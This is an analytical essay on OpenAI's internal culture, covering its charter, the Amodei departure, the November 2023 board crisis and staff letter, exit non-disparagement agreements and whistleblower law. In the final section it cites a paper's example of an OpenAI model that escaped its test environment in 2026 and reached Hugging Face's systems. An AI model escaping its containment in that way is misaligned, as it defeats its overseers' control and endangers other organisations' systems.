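In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also made the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise contradicted the race argument, though OpenAI would decide which rivals were safety-conscious enough. OpenAI left the promise out when it later rewrote its principles. In the charter, OpenAI also warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research.

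The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office in August 2019 for a profile in MIT Technology Review, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (2020). Her access was limited, and she could mingle with employees at only one lunch. But she also did nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends of the company and outside experts, and obtained internal documents. Many insiders insisted on anonymity because they lacked permission to talk or feared retaliation. Hao concluded that competition and the need for money had worn away the founding ideals of openness and collaboration, and that OpenAI was "obsessed" with secrecy, its image and its employees' loyalty.

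Hao called OpenAI's charter "sacred" and reported that the company based pay partly on how closely staff followed it. The link to pay is her most concrete finding about the charter. The company's grading scheme expected junior staff to understand the charter and senior staff to hold colleagues to it. This is documented evidence that the company rewarded commitment to its beliefs. But the charter also made promises about safety and sharing benefits, so an employee could cite it against the executives. How the scheme worked in practice would depend on whether managers marked people down for doing so, and Hao gave no example either way.

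Hao also wrote that Brockman recited the charter "like scripture". She printed his simpler explanation, that he knew the lines because he had spent a lot of time getting the wording exactly right. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) went further and gave the charter an "almost biblical quality", but its evidence was Hao's two phrases. Hao also reported that employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, mostly as a fun way to bond. Their estimates differed widely, and only half the lab expected it within 15 years, which is evidence against a uniform creed.

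Altman responded to the profile in an email to staff, which Hao later obtained and printed, but OpenAI did not publish a rebuttal. He accepted as fair the criticism that outsiders' picture of OpenAI did not match the reality, and proposed to deal with it mainly through better public messaging. He defended the company's increased confidentiality as a sensible adaptation. He was most troubled that somebody had leaked internal documents, and told staff that the company was investigating. His private admission supports Hao's account of a gap between image and practice, but it doesn't settle whether the secrecy was justified. OpenAI then refused to speak to Hao for three years. Musk, who had left the board in 2018, wrote on Twitter that OpenAI "should be more open". The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, himself a past critic of the company, thought the profile had the tone of a hit piece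 but revealed nothing that warranted it.

### Why Amodei's group left

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and led its safety work and later its research. At the end of 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and a group of colleagues, and they founded Anthropic. Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) reports that people at OpenAI called this "The Divorce". Her chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025) attributes the split mainly to concerns about safety. Amodei took seriously the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. He objected that Altman had not been open about the Microsoft deal and told people what they wanted to hear, and he thought such habits in someone building AGI were a danger to everybody.

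Keach Hagey and Berber Jin (2026) add a long list of personal quarrels in a Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. Hagey had written a biography of Altman with his cooperation. Their account begins in 2016 at a group house where the Amodeis lived. Brockman argued there that the makers of AI should tell the whole American public what was coming, while Dario Amodei wanted to tell the government first. In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of what each employee had contributed. Between 10 and 20 percent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel. Later that year Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei considered this close to treason, since those powers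 include Russia and China, and he thought about quitting.

Dario Amodei stayed in 2018 because Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job as CEO. Dario and his sister Daniela kept Brockman off the language-model project, and Daniela offered to step down as its co-leader rather than let him join. Dario was angry when he learned that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. In another confrontation, Altman accused the siblings of getting colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. He named an executive as his source, but when Daniela called her into the room, the executive said she knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said it.

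Amodei told Altman that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Both someone who believed Altman was dangerous and someone who wanted his power would want these terms. The row about Obama is hard to see as a safety issue. A memo from Amodei's last weeks is better evidence that he acted on principle. In it he contrasted companies that improve the world by selling products with companies that do safety research for the public good, and said the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. When OpenAI announced the departures in December 2020, Altman said the group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research, so the two sides described the difference in similar terms at the time.

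In a 2024 podcast interview, Amodei denied the popular account that the group left because they disliked the Microsoft deal or commercialisation as such, and pointed out that he had helped commercialise GPT-3. He said the dispute was about how to do these things. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker drew on more than 200 pages of notes that he took while at OpenAI. He wrote them at the time, but he was a party to the dispute.

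The motives of the people who followed Dario matter as much as his own. Nearly a dozen employees left with the siblings, according to Hagey and Jin, and most of them had nothing to gain from Dario's rank at OpenAI. They may have shared his fears or simply trusted him more than Altman. In *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, someone who often talked to Anthropic's founders at the time recalls grown adults saying that Altman would "bring the end of the world", and calls this "an incredibly productive rallying cry". Seeing Altman as a common enemy could have united the group whether or not its fears were sound.

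Colleagues outside the group complained that it was secretive. OpenAI's staff were used to sharing work in company-wide Slack channels and a single code repository. Two people told Weinberg and colleagues that Amodei's safety team, and later the team he led that built GPT-3, kept many of their channels and repositories private. Amodei often wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. From 2018 he pressed OpenAI to review research before publication, in case the knowledge itself was dangerous or helped a rival state. Hagey and Jin report that his circle was known as "the pandas", after the panda outfit he wore to Daniela's wedding.

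Some of the secrecy that Hao found in 2019 therefore came from the people most worried about safety, not only from executives protecting the company's image. Their fear of theft by foreign governments is a reasonable explanation for restricting access to code. But the restriction also meant that colleagues could no longer check the work and had to trust the group's judgement.

### Chants, an effigy and a bunker

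The stories that most resemble religious ritual are about Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and date from after the split. Hao and Charlie Warzel first reported two of them in The Atlantic on 19 November 2023, two days after the board removed Altman. Three employees who had worked with Sutskever told them that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader. He constantly repeated the phrase "feel the AGI", and he led employees in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party, held at a science museum in San Francisco. The article names no witness to the chant, but the whole party would have heard it, so a false account would have been easy to deny.

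The chant was probably at least partly a joke. Staff liked the phrase enough to make it a reaction emoji on Slack, and shouting a slogan at an office party is also common at companies without apocalyptic beliefs.

The second story has fewer witnesses. Sutskever commissioned a local artist to make a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, one that does not pursue the aims people intend, and burned it at a retreat for the company's leaders. The Atlantic attributed this to "two people familiar with the event", who may or may not have been there. Hao's book gives a fuller version. The figure stood for an AGI that had seemed good until OpenAI discovered it was deceiving them, and Sutskever told the assembled scientists that they had a duty to destroy it. Readers soon pointed out that many people in San Francisco's technology industry go to Burning Man, a Nevada desert festival that ends with the burning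 of a huge wooden figure. To them, burning the effigy may have seemed a familiar kind of theatre with a serious point.

Hao's book also contains a third story. In 2023, according to people who were present, Sutskever told researchers, "We’re definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He reasoned that governments would want the technology badly enough to put its makers in danger, and added that getting into the bunker would be "optional". One researcher told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture". Fortune (2025) repeated the bunker passage and noted that Hao had interviewed some 90 current and former employees for the book. Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI replied to Fortune. The bunker remark is evidence only about one founder and perhaps his circle, but it is better evidence of sincere belief than the chant, because it came with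 a practical argument and other people told Hao that he often brought the subject up.

Hao wrote or co-wrote all three of the main accounts: the 2020 profile, the Atlantic article and the book. Their religious imagery therefore largely reflects one observer's view of the company, including the references to scripture and a spiritual leader and the "religious ferocity" with which she says both sides at OpenAI discussed AGI. She had many sources and her facts have mostly held up, but repeating the imagery across three works doesn't corroborate it. OpenAI did not cooperate with the book. In 2025 Altman wrote that the company had taken part in only two books about it, neither by Hao, and complained of people "intent on twisting things".

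### The six features at OpenAI

Selection by belief is the best supported of the six. The founders used the mission to recruit, and the charter was a factor in pay. In 2023, most of the executives a Wired reporter asked doubted that anyone who didn't expect AGI could work there comfortably. But OpenAI was much larger by then, and the executives were describing who would want to join, not whom they turned away.

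The evidence on leaders' authority, by contrast, counts against calling OpenAI cult-like. In 2018 Altman and Amodei agreed that staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei listed his objections to Brockman at a staff meeting, and the Amodeis prevailed over a co-founder. No one at OpenAI in these years had the final say on much. Amodei's own circle was more cohesive, but nobody has described its members as giving up their judgement to him.

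Hao found that employees worked long hours, talked about their jobs through meals and treated AI research as an identity. Brockman got married at the office in November 2019, with Sutskever officiating and a robot hand carrying the rings. None of this shows that managers demanded such devotion. The evidence that people withheld information is stronger, since Amodei's private channels and Altman's conflicting promises both kept colleagues from knowing things that affected them. Nobody reports that OpenAI discouraged staff from reading its critics.

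Doubters fared better than the religious language suggests. Amodei had opposed his colleagues for years when Altman made him vice president of research in 2019 and promised him the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Altman told the board that, as a condition of the promotion, Amodei had agreed not to disparage projects that he doubted but colleagues wanted to pursue. Altman's later accusation of plotting and his reaction to the leak suggest that he was less tolerant of criticism taken to the board or the press instead of to him. Amodei was also a star researcher, and a junior employee might have had a harder time.

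Leaving OpenAI evidently did not ruin the people who went to Anthropic, since they raised $124 million within months. Hao writes that effective altruists in Silicon Valley largely worked, lived and dated among themselves, so a safety researcher could move from OpenAI to Anthropic and keep the same friends. Someone who left the movement would have suffered socially. It is harder to judge how less prominent employees fared after leaving, because the restrictive terms in OpenAI's exit agreements became public only in 2024.

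## The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. By the end of the following Monday, nearly all the company's employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back. The signatories included Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, though from outside the revolt looked like mass devotion to a leader.

### From Friday to Tuesday

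Four directors removed Altman: Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security. In public they said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". They also removed Brockman from the board, and he and three senior researchers resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

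Negotiations over Altman's return began on Saturday and failed. The directors also talked briefly with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run OpenAI. On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, to lead OpenAI, and dozens of employees announced they were resigning. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research group and offered jobs to the rest of the staff.

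The letter became public on Monday 20 November with about 500 signatures and had more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at the end of the day at 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent. The staff wrote only that they "may" quit and join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023).

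Brockman later described how the protest spread, in an interview summarised in Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. Employees left the office, cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and crowded into houses and backyards around the Bay Area, where people gave speeches about what to do next. So many opened the shared online document to add their signatures that Google Docs temporarily crashed. Brockman had reason to remember the week fondly, since he was one of the two men the staff wanted back, but the signature counts support his account of the protest's scale.

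Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair.

Early on Monday, Murati and several colleagues had posted the same sentence on X: "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Lifton would have noticed the stock phrase, but it also describes the employees' bargaining position quite accurately, and it doesn't mention Altman. Only the employees knew how to build the company's models, so if they left together the directors would control very little. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* reads the slogan this way.

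### Loyalty to Altman

The resignations are better evidence of loyalty than the letter is. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, so they took a real risk. The dozens who announced their resignations on Sunday probably did too. But those who resigned may have been protesting against the board as much as supporting Altman, because the directors had removed a successful chief executive and would not explain why.

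Murati wanted Altman back in November 2023 even though, by her account, he had undermined her and set executives against each other. She described this in video testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported from the courtroom in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She said that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust.

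Sutskever is an even clearer case. Before the dismissal, he sent a 52-page memo to the three other directors who voted for it. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he said he had thought firing Altman was the right response and had considered it for at least a year. Yet on the Monday after the dismissal, he signed the letter and wrote that he had "never intended to harm OpenAI", as Fortune (2023) reported. At the trial on 11 May 2026, he explained that he had put his life into the company and "didn't want it to be destroyed", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

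It is unclear how many ordinary employees felt the same. A former employee who signed the letter told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025 that many colleagues "didn't really trust Sam even back then" and thought they were choosing between signing and the death of the company. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had expected staff not "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. He misjudged them, but he had worked with them for years, and if he remembers his expectation correctly, he had not noticed any widespread reverence for Altman.

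### Belief in the mission

In their letter, the staff appealed to OpenAI's mission and accused the directors of putting it at risk. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers called the employees "mission-driven" and saw no reason to doubt that their support for Altman was genuine.

The directors could also appeal to the mission. According to Sutskever's deposition, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in substance, that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Her answer enraged people, but it was at least a possible reading of a charter that put humanity ahead of the company. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure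 these were not among them.

Sincere belief in the mission therefore doesn't predict which side an employee would take. Many believers could reasonably have signed because they saw no safety reason for the dismissal and thought a ruined OpenAI would help nobody. Others had reason to be uneasy about the result. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI and had joined because of the mission, testified that the new directors lacked the "same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The plan to move to Microsoft was also odd for people who cared most about non-profit control of AGI, though they may have believed they could continue the same work there.

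Altman testified that he could have made "a ton of money" and had an easier life at Microsoft but "cared about the mission and the people" (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He was defending himself against a claim that he had betrayed that mission, so his statement adds little evidence.

### The share sale

When the board acted, employees were about to sell some of their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer, in which buyers offer existing holders a set price for their shares. The deal valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close in early December, but the buyers had not yet sent the money. During the crisis, Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* was more cautious, citing a person with knowledge of the matter who said that Thrive was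 pressing ahead on the assumption that Altman would return and that the plan would be in jeopardy if he did not.

The amounts were large for ordinary staff as well as founders. Base salaries typically started at $300,000, with equity packages worth $2 million over four years, according to Best of AI's summary of a December 2023 Business Insider report. Earlier that year, a smaller share sale had valued the company at $27 billion to $29 billion. If an employee's equity rose in proportion to the company's value, a package worth $2 million at the earlier price would have been worth about $6 million at the new one. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match employees' pay, and one employee doubted that this would make up for the equity they would lose, according to Wccftech, which drew on the same report.

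Some signatories admitted that this mattered. One told Business Insider, in a remark DailyAI repeats, that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. The former employee who spoke to Obsolete personally had millions at stake and described many conversations, on Slack and elsewhere, about what the crisis would do to the tender. Both spoke anonymously, and the second was angry with the company. But people seldom falsely claim to have acted for money, so both are probably telling the truth about their own reasons. Their accounts are weaker evidence of other employees' motives, although the Slack messages would show how common the worry was if anyone produced them.

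In their letter to the attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers said there was "zero support" for the "outrageous claim" that employees had acted solely for money. By saying "solely", they rejected only the least plausible version of the claim. An employee could have wanted the money, thought the board incompetent and believed in the mission, and the money might still have been enough to make them sign.

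The sale went ahead after Altman's return and closed in early 2024 at a valuation of about $80 billion. The staff therefore did have money at stake, but this doesn't prove that they signed because of it.

### Pressure and fear

The evidence that employees were pressured to sign the letter is weak. Best of AI's summary of the Business Insider article says "many" employees felt pressured, while Wccftech's says "some", but both describe the same article and so count as one source. Wccftech's writer doubted that the staff had formed a cult-like bond. A reader who commented on Obsolete's article claimed to know a number of people who did not fully support the letter but signed under "overwhelming pressure". The commenter guessed that they were a minority, but reasonably added that anyone who signed out of fear would be unlikely to tell a casual acquaintance.

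It is easy to believe that employees felt pressure to sign, even without threats. People signed the letter by name, and reporters soon picked out Sutskever's. By Monday evening, only 23 of the company's 770 employees had not signed, and Altman, whose return their colleagues were demanding, might soon be their boss again. The jump from 500 signatures to more than 700 in a few hours might reflect this pressure, but it might equally reflect people waking up and reading their messages.

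Toner went further, saying that employees feared Altman himself. In May 2024 she told the podcast *The TED AI Show* that people had seen him retaliate against critics and "were really afraid of what might happen to them", as Quartz reported. She also thought that staff seemed to face a choice between his return and the company's destruction, and that they had the tender to think about. According to Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*, she said that people who had had terrible experiences with him found it very hard to say so while he might still return. OpenAI responded with a statement from Taylor, who said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject.

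As a director, Toner spoke to executives and would have heard complaints that ordinary staff did not. She said that some executives had given the board screenshots and documents, and had since tried to "minimise" what they told it, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. But she had also lost her seat because the staff backed Altman, which gives her a reason to prefer fear as the explanation over the possibility that they thought she had done a bad job. She did not name any employee who was afraid. One staff member, Chelsea Voss, posted at about the time of the crisis that she felt safe expressing herself to leadership. Her post is no better as evidence of the general climate, since praising one's employer in public carries little risk.

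### What the lawsuit added

In his suit, Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's charitable purpose, and several of the people involved testified under oath. Unlike podcast guests, sworn witnesses can be prosecuted for lying and have to answer hostile questions. The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman's critics were right about him.

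In sworn video testimony quoted by Fortune (2026), Toner attributed the dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause. Robertson and colleagues add that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much. This is good evidence that the company's managers kept facts from the board that was supposed to supervise them. Her claim about frightened staff comes from the podcast, and none of these trial reports describes her repeating it under oath.

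McCauley testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. She also said that after the dismissal the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." If the calls took place, the two men helped to organise the revolt and it was less spontaneous than it seemed. But McCauley was passing on what others had told the board, and her oath only makes it more likely that she did so honestly.

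Sutskever's deposition shows that his memo and Murati's testimony overlap too much to count as two independent accounts. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. He had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He now thinks that secondhand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation". Murati's own evidence that Altman told people what they wanted to hear, and continued to do so after his return, is stronger because she watched it happen and Amodei had made the same complaint before he left in 2020.

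Sutskever also testified under oath that he was not worried that weekend about losing his equity. His stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, and he said in the deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had by then founded a competing lab, so his interests lay partly with OpenAI and partly against it. According to CTech, he testified that he deliberately stayed off the internet during the weekend and at first did not know about the revolt. His testimony is therefore poor evidence of the mood among the staff, though it is good evidence of his own change of mind.

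### What could have separated the explanations

Almost any of these motives, if common enough, would have produced a letter that nearly everyone signed. Suppose two companies have 770 employees each. At one, 80 percent of the staff are devoted to the chief executive, and at the other only 20 percent are. Everyone else at both companies holds shares that would lose most of their value if he left. Nearly everyone would sign at either company, so a 97 percent turnout is about equally likely at both, a likelihood ratio close to 1.

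A confidential survey would have told the two companies apart by asking employees whether they would still want him back if their shares kept their value either way. If ten randomly chosen employees answered honestly and eight said yes, that result would be more than 4,000 times as probable at the first company as at the second. Similarly, a secret ballot on the letter would have helped detect pressure from colleagues. If support fell sharply once nobody could see the names, that would suggest that many had signed to avoid standing out.

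Comparing employees with large and small shareholdings would have been less useful, because almost everyone signed. Only 23 people didn't, and some of them may have been on holiday. The order in which people signed has a different flaw. Long-serving employees tended to have both more shares and more years with Altman, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

If the directors had held out, each employee would have had to decide whether to follow Altman to a company that few of them wanted to work for, on a verbal promise about pay. That would have been the best test, because those who went at a clear financial loss would have shown real attachment to him or to their colleagues. A former employee who was still in touch with the staff told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". The board gave way on Tuesday, so most of the 747 never had to choose.

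## OpenAI's exit agreements and the cost of speaking

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. People who left individually learned of these terms, but most of the employees who threatened to leave in November 2023 never found out about them. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, and her outlet, Vox, published the documents five days later.

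### How the papers worked

OpenAI's staff often received most of their expected pay in shares, and they assumed that vested shares were theirs for good. But OpenAI was a private company, so they could usually turn the shares into money only at the tender offers it arranged from time to time. The company could therefore put pressure on a leaver either by threatening to cancel the shares or by threatening to block their sale. It did both, in roughly this order:

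1. The incorporation papers of the company that held the staff's shares, dated 10 April 2023, gave OpenAI the power. Leavers who did not sign a general release within 60 days would lose their vested shares. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's holding to zero, and it alone decided who could sell in a tender offer.
2. On leaving, the employee received a letter that repeated the 60-day deadline and told them to sign a release of claims "in order to retain such Units", meaning their vested shares. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue.
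3. The release went much further. It banned the employee from criticising OpenAI for life and from revealing that the agreement existed. In return, the employee got only the shares they already owned.
4. The time to decide could be much shorter than 60 days. In two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after seven. When one leaver asked for two more weeks to review them, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".
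5. One former employee hired a lawyer and still refused. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his shares and told him that he would not be able to sell them in future tender offers.

The last threat allowed OpenAI to say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, although shares are of little use to an owner who can't sell them. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested shares was "egregious and unusual".

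Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019. The public did not learn of it for about five years, largely because people who signed could not mention it. The online post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that the agreements silenced hundreds of former employees, and adds that many current staff were unaware of this.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and Leike's resignation

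Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He resigned in April 2024 after, in his words, "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", and he refused to sign the exit agreement. TIME reported that the shares he risked losing were worth about $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote that they probably made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the family would have had no more than about $350,000 without the shares.

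He wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI but was not sure yet what he would say, and that media attention scared him a little. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so by refusing he kept the right to give his opinion but not to disclose company information. His refusal strongly suggests that he was sincere, but it does not show that his forecast about OpenAI was right. He probably kept his shares, since OpenAI soon promised not to cancel anyone's, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

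Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Both resigned in the week of Piper's first report. At first Leike announced only "I resigned," and many people wondered whether a contract was keeping him quiet. That Friday morning, before OpenAI had promised anything, he said the company had moved away from a culture focused on safety. He also said his team had been starved of resources, although OpenAI had publicly promised it 20 percent of the computing power it had secured. The exit terms evidently did not stop him from speaking, perhaps because he hadn't signed them.

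Leike's complaint about computing power is the easier one to check, because OpenAI must have records of what each team received. His complaint about culture is one senior person's view, though he was unusually well placed to judge how the company treated safety work. Altman conceded there was much more to do on safety. Leike joined Anthropic later that month and may already have been in talks with it when he wrote.

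### The apology and the release

On 18 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested shares and never would. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling those shares, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Altman's signature appears three times in the incorporation papers. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that imposed silence. The signatures prove that all three men approved the terms, but not that Altman had read them, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers put in front of them. When Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly. Kwon said his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, but his account leaves open why OpenAI did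 not tell former staff until after Piper's report.

Todor Markov, a former researcher, later said in a declaration filed in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit practices, according to Fortune (2025). Markov was on the staff when Altman gave his explanation, but he worked at Anthropic by the time he made the declaration. He was in a position to report what Altman told employees, but his claim about what Altman knew is an inference, though the signatures give it some support.

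By 22 May, OpenAI had announced that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from the old ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to disparage the employee. Senior people have the most bargaining power to get one, so the exception may cover some of those who know most. OpenAI kept its discretion over tender offers. Its spokesperson said only that former employees had been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which does not assure critics of the company that they will be able to sell.

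OpenAI's exit papers fit "high cost of leaving" better than any of the other five features. The company's own documents and emails show that it threatened to take both property and the right to criticise from people who left. But nobody has shown that it ever carried out the threat to cancel shares. A commercial motive is enough to explain the terms, because any company about to sell shares at a high price wants to avoid bad publicity, whatever its staff believe about AGI. The staff's reaction also counts against the idea that they were docile followers, since sources inside OpenAI told Vox that the news caused a "firestorm" there.

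### The letter and the complaint

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI. Five of them signed by name, and all five had left the company: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six, four current employees and two former ones, signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Nanda was the only person to sign by name while working at a frontier lab. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

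The signatories argued that employees were among the few people able to hold the labs to account, but that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked the labs to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested shares.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to report such concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
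3. They would let staff raise these concerns in public as well, provided trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The signatories agreed that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, they would use it before going public. Until then, they wanted to remain free to speak publicly.

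All four principles concern risks from the technology. They would have done little for an employee who thought that colleagues deferred too much to the chief executive, or that managers excluded doubters, unless that behaviour also made a model more dangerous.

Other insiders went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment regulator. In a letter of 1 July 2024, a representative of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers urged the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. The whistleblowers had already filed a formal complaint, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Whistleblowers Blog reported that they alleged OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. If so, employees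 might have feared losing their shares if they told a regulator about possible fraud. Grassley, a Republican senator who has long campaigned against such agreements, wrote to OpenAI that its terms might be "stifling" legally protected disclosures.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. In the summer of 2024, Oliver Habryka wrote in an online discussion that the company had asked at least some employees never to disparage it and never to mention having agreed to this. He said he was relying on private information. Nanda, who had no shares to lose, then confirmed that he had signed such an agreement in return for a cash payment when he left Anthropic in mid-2022, after six months there.

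He also published the wording. Each side had promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, and to keep the agreement secret. The clause did not cover disclosures protected by British employment law, or reports to police and regulators. Anthropic had paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement to him and negotiate changes. OpenAI, by contrast, had pushed back when people asked for time to consult a lawyer.

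Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested shares. He wrote that it had included such terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka objected that the agreements he had seen were perfectly clear and banned signers from mentioning their promise not to disparage the company. Anthropic then said it was not claiming to have "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement".

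The reply confirms the main allegation, although McCandlish's first version understated the secrecy. Anthropic began changing its terms two weeks after Piper's report about OpenAI, but described them publicly only after Habryka raised the matter. The financial pressure was much weaker than at OpenAI, since someone who refused gave up severance pay they had not yet earned. Not everyone received the offer; one person who left in 2023 said he had not. Founders of ordinary start-ups pointed out that lawyers' standard severance templates include both clauses. Even so, the ban on mentioning the agreement left outsiders unable to tell who was free to speak, as OpenAI's had.

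McCandlish also mentioned an anonymous line for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more capable models safely. In 2024, reports went to McCandlish by default, and an employee who didn't trust him could go to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei. An employee worried about her brother's influence over the staff would probably have found this awkward, and the line only covered breaches of the policy anyway.

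### What the law protects

American law only partly protects employees like Kokotajlo. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Private employees are generally protected only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of broken laws. The paper's example is an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government of that danger beforehand.

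Three newer measures apply to AI more directly:

| Measure | Status in 2026 | Disclosures it covers | Who may receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Dangers from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage; breaches of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with power to act |
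| EU whistleblower directive, as extended by the AI Act | In force; the extension to AI Act breaches dates from August 2026 | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, now including the AI Act | Internal channels and authorities; the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal) | A bill, not a law | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and superiors able to act |

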